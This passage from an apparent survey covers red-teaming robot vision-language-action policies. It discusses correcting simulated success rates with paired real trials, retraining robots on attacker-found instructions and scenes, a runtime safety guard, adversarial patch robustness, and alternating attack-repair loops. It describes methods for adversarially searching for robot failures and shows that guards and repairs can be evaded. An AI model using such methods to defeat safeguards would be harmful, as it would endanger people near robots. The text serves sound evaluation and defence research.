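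Rewarding an attacker for failures that the simulators agree on encourages it to find the errors they share. A tester could instead keep one simulator out of the search and use it only to check the results. The backward algorithm described earlier does something similar when it takes failures from a simulator that needs less compute and checks them in a more detailed one. The main drawback is that the tester must rebuild every scene, including its objects and success test, for the second simulator.

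### Correcting a success rate with paired trials

A few real trials can correct the average result of many simulated ones. The method is prediction-powered inference, which Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply to robots. Let f be the simulated result for a scene and Y the real result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The corrected success rate is

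average of f over many simulated scenes + average of (Y − f) over the paired scenes.

The second term measures how far the simulator is off. For example, a tester draws 1,050 bowl scenes at random, simulates them all and sets up a random 50 on a real table. Those 50 give the following results:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 29 | 7 |
| Simulated failure | 2 | 12 |

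The robot succeeds in 36 of the 50 simulated runs (72%) but only 31 of the 50 real ones (62%), so the simulated success rate is 10 points too high. If the robot succeeds in 70% of the other 1,000 simulated scenes, subtracting those 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

The standard error of this estimate is 6.0 points, compared with 6.9 for the 50 real trials alone. Matching it without simulation would take about 65 real trials, so the simulation saves about 15. More simulation would hardly help, because the uncertainty in the correction would leave a standard error of 5.8 points even with unlimited simulated scenes.

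The correction is worth making only if Y − f varies less than Y. When real and simulated results vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. In the example it is 0.61.

Badithela and colleagues found savings of a similar size. They tested policies on about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time. The method saved more than 25% of the hardware trials for a simple diffusion policy, where the correlation was 0.72, and more than 20% for π0, where it was 0.59. On an easier set of starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved no trials.

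Their extra simulated objects came from a library of 3D models, which they filtered to resemble the real ones. The method's guarantee assumes that both sets come from the same distribution. If the library's objects were easier to grasp, the corrected success rate would be too high, and the paired trials couldn't reveal the error.

### Why the real trials must come from the attacker's scenes

An attacker can break the same assumption much more severely. Suppose it finds 200 scenes in which the simulated robot succeeds only 20% of the time. Half of the scenes expose real weaknesses, and the real robot also succeeds in 20% of them. The other half are mostly false failures, and the real robot succeeds in 90% of them. The real robot's success rate over all 200 scenes is therefore 55%.

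If the tester applies the 10-point correction from the random bowl scenes, the estimate becomes 10%. The correction goes in the wrong direction because the simulator is too easy on average but too hard in the scenes that the attacker selected. More paired trials on ordinary scenes would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

The tester should instead finish the search, then draw scenes at random from the attacker's 200 and run them on the real robot. Real success would then exceed simulated success by about 35 points on average, and adding this to the simulated average gives the correct 55%. Testing only the 20 worst scenes wouldn't work, because the simulator's error may be different there. The tester can still use the simulated scores from the search, because the paired trials also correct for scenes that made the list by bad luck.

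The result applies only to the attacker's list. It doesn't measure how often the robot fails in ordinary use, which would require trials on ordinary scenes, or identify which of the 200 failures are false.

Random selection may also waste hardware trials on scenes that teach the tester little. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to choose real trials more efficiently, using a budget of 100 trials and varying the camera, table height and object position. A tester who favours some scenes can still correct the simulator, but has to record each scene's chance of selection and give more weight to the less likely ones. A scene with no chance of selection can't contribute to the correction.

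### Credibility rules for vehicle simulators

Vehicle regulators have begun to require evidence about the simulator as well as the car. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first international rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. An amendment proposed two weeks earlier, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

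The International Organization for Standardization has since published a method for assessing virtual test environments, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* explains that the standard covers a simulator's performance, its development process and how testers use it. Manufacturers can submit the results as evidence under the UN rules, but must still meet the rules' own requirements.

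Such assessments can leave a lot to judgement. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls the European Commission's credibility rules general and qualitative. It adds that these rules, like four other frameworks it reviews, are designed for single models, although a vehicle simulator may combine separate models of the car, its sensors and the traffic.

The part of the ISO standard most relevant to red-teaming is about how testers use the simulator. A manufacturer that searches for failures in the simulator could repeat a random sample of them on a test track and report how many recur.

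## Repairing robot policies with the failures found

A developer can train the robot on a list of failing inputs and use the result to judge whether the failures came from real weaknesses or from one attacker's habits. If the weaknesses are real, the retrained robot should also do better on inputs that the attacker never produced. Otherwise, it will improve mainly on that attacker's inputs.

### Pairing old demonstrations with new wordings

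Srikanth and colleagues repair failures caused by an instruction's wording without recording new movements. For each task, they have 50 demonstrations labelled with the same instruction. They split these into nine groups, keep the original label for one group and give each of the others an instruction that Q-DIG found. The robot then learns that all nine instructions call for the same movements.

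For each task, they trained on eight of Q-DIG's instructions and kept two for testing. They did the same with instructions from ERT and from Rephrase, which uses neither pictures nor feedback. The table shows average success on LIBERO-Goal over seven instructions per task: the original and two unseen ones from each method.

| Robot | No repair | Trained on Rephrase | Trained on ERT | Trained on Q-DIG |
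|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.9% | 55.8% | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| π0.5 | 76.8% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 33.9% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 49.4% |

Q-DIG came first only for GR00T N1.6. For π0.5, plain rephrasing worked as well as either search.

With Rephrase, OpenVLA-OFT's success on the original instructions fell from 97% to 62%. Srikanth and colleagues suspect that the robot overfitted to irrelevant quirks of the text. One bad training run could also explain the drop, since Rephrase helped the other two robots and was the best method for OpenVLA-OFT in SimplerEnv. Srikanth's team repeated the training for Q-DIG with five different splits of its instructions, and success on the unseen instructions averaged 87%, with little variation.

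In SimplerEnv, success on unseen instructions rose from 37.0% to 60.5% with Rephrase, 54.3% with ERT and 52.2% with Q-DIG. Srikanth and colleagues point out that Q-DIG leads, with 63.6% against 61.5% for Rephrase, if they exclude the task of opening the top drawer, which the unrepaired robot confused with similar tasks. Excluding it is generous to Q-DIG because, if the five tasks carry equal weight, the robot trained on Q-DIG's instructions opened the drawer about 7% of the time, compared with 43% for ERT and 57% for Rephrase.

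The LIBERO-Goal averages also mix Q-DIG's own instructions with those of other methods. Separating them shows how far the repair carried over:

| Robot trained on Q-DIG | Original instructions | Rephrase's | ERT's | Q-DIG's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% to 94% | 90% to 85% | 66% to 67% | 64% to 89% |
| π0.5 | 97% to 96% | 91% to 96% | 62% to 71% | 68% to 73% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77% to 65% | 28% to 48% | 18% to 38% | 34% to 55% |

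After training on Q-DIG's instructions, OpenVLA-OFT gained 25 points on new Q-DIG instructions but almost nothing on ERT's, so it seems to have learned the style of Q-DIG's instructions. Training it on ERT's instructions helped more broadly, raising success on Q-DIG's from 64% to 76%. GR00T N1.6 gained about 20 points on all three kinds of altered instruction, which is much better evidence that the failures exposed a general weakness.

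On the real JACO arm, the instruction for pushing a Coke can failed in all ten attempts before the repair and succeeded in seven of ten after it. Another instruction went from eight successes to nine. Neither instruction was in the training data. The first improvement is very unlikely to be chance, but the second could easily be. Srikanth and colleagues report no real-world trials of the repaired robot with the original wording, so any drop in performance on that wording would have gone unnoticed.

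### Copying the robot's own rare successes

To repair failures caused by a changed scene, Zhao and colleagues train the robot on its own successes, so they need no human demonstrations of the hard scenes. New labels can't repair these failures, because a demonstration with the bowl in one place doesn't show how to reach it in another. For each scene in which the robot both failed and succeeded, they keep the shortest successful rollout and train the robot to imitate it. They discard the longer ones because several different solutions to one scene can confuse a robot that learns by imitation. They also mix in 10% of the original training data.

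The table shows success before and after training on Q-DEG's scenes. The last row uses the one-fifth of those scenes that the researchers kept out of training.

| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIBERO-Spatial | 96.8% to 89.6% | 96.2% to 93.8% | 98.4% to 95.6% |
| Random sampling near the original | 29% to 49% | 56% to 78% | 77% to 88% |
| CMA-ES rewarded only for failure | 28% to 30% | 46% to 76% | 55% to 58% |
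| Q-DEG | 55% to 56% | 47% to 69% | 38% to 82% |

π0.5's rise from 38% to 82% is the largest, but much of it didn't depend on Q-DEG. On the same test scenes, π0.5 reached 62% after training on random scenes near the original, 70% after training on those from plain CMA-ES, and 72% after training on scenes drawn evenly from the whole permitted range. More than half of the gain was therefore available from practice in varied scenes of almost any kind. On the CMA-ES scenes, Q-DEG's training added only three points, while the evenly drawn scenes added five.

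OpenVLA-OFT provides the best evidence for Q-DEG. It gained 30 points on scenes from a different search, CMA-ES, and 22 on Q-DEG's own. However, all the searches varied the same 25 numbers in the same ten tasks, so the result is little evidence of how the policy would do with a new object or in a different kitchen.

π0-FAST hardly improved on Q-DEG's scenes, and training on the CMA-ES scenes cut its success there from 55% to 37%. Perhaps many of its rare successes were lucky, in which case copying them would not make it more reliable.

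Zhao and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real Kinova JACO arm, running each policy 20 times on each of two tasks: reaching for a bowl at the centre of the table and reaching for one next to a plate. They had trained every policy only in simulation, and gave the unrepaired one the same amount of extra training on its original demonstrations. The policy trained on Q-DEG's scenes brought the gripper to the correct bowl more consistently than the others did. However, a trial counted as a success once the gripper was around the bowl's rim, so the arm didn't have to lift anything. With 20 trials each, two policies that succeed about half the time must differ by roughly 30 percentage points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. Both tasks were also ordinary ones, so the trials test whether varied practice helps a policy move from simulator to hardware, but don't establish whether the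 failures Q-DEG found still happen.

Goel and colleagues tested their repair on the failures they had found. They used reinforcement learning in simulation to retrain their plug controllers on deformed plugs, and success on those plugs rose from 20–45% to 80–95%. On hardware, without further training, success rose from 22.5% to 90% for one deformed plug and from 55% to 82.5% for the other, with little change on the normal plug. These are the clearest real-world gains in this literature, but the controllers had trained on the same shapes used in the test. Testing a third deformed shape, not used in training, would have shown whether the improvement extended to new shapes.

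### Halting the robot or rewording its instructions

A developer can also add a safeguard without changing the policy's weights. Zhang and colleagues built SimpleVLA-Guard, a small network that reads π0's internal activity at every step and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops.

The guard's dataset contains 400 safe and 400 unsafe rollouts from ten tasks. The 160 rollouts from two of those tasks were kept for testing, and the other 640 were split into 70% for training and 30% for validation. Half of the 400 safe rollouts contained a hazard that the robot had avoided, so the guard couldn't succeed just by recognising a knife. For unsafe rollouts, training gives the first step no weight and later steps steadily more, which discourages the guard from judging by the opening image. The threshold at each stage of the task is the score that only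 5% of safe rollouts exceed.

| | Tasks used in training | Two tasks kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rollouts without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Unsafe rollouts with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success in ordinary scenes | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

The guard cut the unsafe rate by 59.5 points on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it missed more dangers and reduced ordinary success by more than twice as much as on familiar ones, presumably through false alarms. The unfamiliar tasks also came from the same suite and the same attacker, so the guard could do even worse in a new kitchen. A guard also doesn't teach the robot to move around the knife, so someone still has to clear the table and restart the task.

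*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) keeps the policy frozen and changes the instructions given to it. As the robot works, a language model uses the camera images to reword the instruction, drawing on wordings that had raised success in earlier rollouts. A predictor estimates whether rewording will help, and if not, the robot gets the original instruction. In the environments used for training, this method improved the π0.5 policy's performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real Franka arm.

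Jeong and colleagues set the predictor's threshold using cases where rewording had done harm, so that the system intervenes in at most a chosen share of such cases. This guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the original ones. An attacker's inputs would come from a different distribution, so the tester would have to reset the threshold using a random sample of them.

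### What the robot forgets

Retraining can damage skills the robot already had. All three robots did worse on ordinary tasks after Q-DEG's repair. With 500 rollouts per robot, the drop for OpenVLA-OFT could be due to chance, but the drops for π0-FAST and π0.5 probably aren't. Zhao and colleagues call the loss minor compared with the gains in hard scenes.

Whether the loss on ordinary scenes is minor depends on how often the robot meets hard ones. If π0.5 met only ordinary scenes and scenes like Q-DEG's, the repair would lose 2.8 points on the first and gain 43.8 on the second, so it would improve overall performance if hard scenes made up more than about 6% of the robot's work. For π0-FAST, which lost 7.2 points and gained 1.3, they would have to make up more than about 85%.

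Studies of forgetting in VLAs appear to disagree. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that strong pretraining and a little replayed data may be enough to prevent forgetting. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when robots learn one real-world task after another, worse than earlier work found in simulation. The severe forgetting occurred without replay, which probably explains much of the disagreement. But the 10% replay in Q-DEG's repair didn't prevent a loss. The real-world results also suggest that simulated tests may understate how much a real robot forgets.

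### Attacking the repaired robot again

Most of these repairs were tested on attacks that the same attacker had produced for the unrepaired robot. These tests overstate how well the repairs work, for two reasons. The held-out attacks follow the same patterns as the attacks used for the repair, as OpenVLA-OFT's results on Q-DIG's instructions showed. They also cover only the weaknesses that the first search found, and a repaired robot may have others, including some that the repair created.

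*VLAGuard* (2026) shows that testing only against weaker adversarial patch attacks can make a repair look far more useful than it is. One version of OpenVLA, trained to resist adversarial patches, partly withstood weaker attacks but failed in 96.6% of rollouts under a stronger, adaptive one. A second training method, which protects the parts of the image that the policy relies on, failed much less often under the strong attack: 13% to 24% of the time on three LIBERO suites and 51% on the Long suite.

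A better test is to run a new search against the repaired robot, with as many rollouts as the first search. A prompted attacker should start without its old examples, and a trained one should be retrained, because otherwise it may keep generating attacks that no longer work. The tester should also run the same search against a control robot given the same amount of extra training on ordinary data, and confirm every failure with fresh rollouts. Neither Q-DIG's repair nor Q-DEG's has been tested this way.

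The tester also has to compare the number of confirmed failures in a fixed number of rollouts before and after the repair, because the worst failure rate can hide an improvement. Suppose a robot has ten weaknesses, each exposed by a different 2% of the inputs an attacker tries, and the repair removes four. A new search will still find the other six, and the worst failure rate may be as high as before. But the share of inputs that expose a weakness has fallen from 20% to 12%, so the search should find fewer confirmed failures.

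### Alternating attack and repair

*RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a list of failures goes out of date. A language model studies failures from the robot's ordinary rollouts, without an attacker, and groups those with a common cause. For each group, it writes one program to detect the failure and another to recover from it. The robot then trains on an equal mix of the original data and demonstrations produced by the recovery programs. On the RoboTwin benchmark, the first round raised π0.5's success rate from 79% to 90%, and the second raised it to 93%.

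After the first round, the old detectors correctly identified only 54% to 72% of the repaired robots' failures across three benchmarks, down from at least 94%. After the language model revised the detectors, they correctly identified at least 93%. An attack list compiled before a repair probably also becomes less useful afterward.

Qi and colleagues also found that the quality of the corrections matters. In a task of picking up rubbish, the original robot achieved 63% of the goal conditions. Training on a separately written recovery for each failure lowered this to 27%, while training on one shared recovery program for each group of failures raised it to 76%, or 84% with extra variations of the failures. They attribute the decline to inconsistent demonstrations, which Zhao and colleagues try to avoid by keeping one success per scene.

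RALLY is the clearest example of alternating between an attacker and a repairer. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests it on policies written as computer code. One language model reads the code and changes the scene to make the policy fail, for example by moving an object partway through the task. Another then rewrites the code. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better in the changed scene and no worse in any earlier one. The cycle runs eight times.

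The attacker's score for a scene is

U = (1 − s₀) × max(0, s_end − s₀),

where s₀ is the policy's success rate before the repair and s_end is its success rate two cycles later. If success rises from 25% to 75%, the score is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. A plate beyond the arm's reach scores zero because no repair helps. A real weakness that the repairer can't fix also scores zero, so this reward suits training better than a safety audit.

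Yoo and colleagues tested the final policies on three benchmarks of altered LIBERO scenes that the attacker had never seen. Average success rose by 14 to 20 points across four systems for writing robot code. On a smaller set of tasks, the full attacker added 14.8 points, an attacker that saw the rollouts but not the code added 2.5, and random scenes added nothing. So the attacker's advantage came mostly from reading the code, and it couldn't read a VLA's weights in the same way.

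Although the repairs all took place in simulation, the gains carried over to a real Franka arm that had to put a can in a box. Successes out of 20 trials rose from 8 to 20 in the original scene, from 0 to 14 with the can partly hidden from the main camera, and from 0 to 20 when the box moved during the task.

*F4R* (2026) starts each round with failures on a real robot. It recreates and varies these failures in simulation, trains the policy on corrected versions, and redeploys it. This can repair weaknesses that a simulated search would miss, but only after the robot has failed in the real world.
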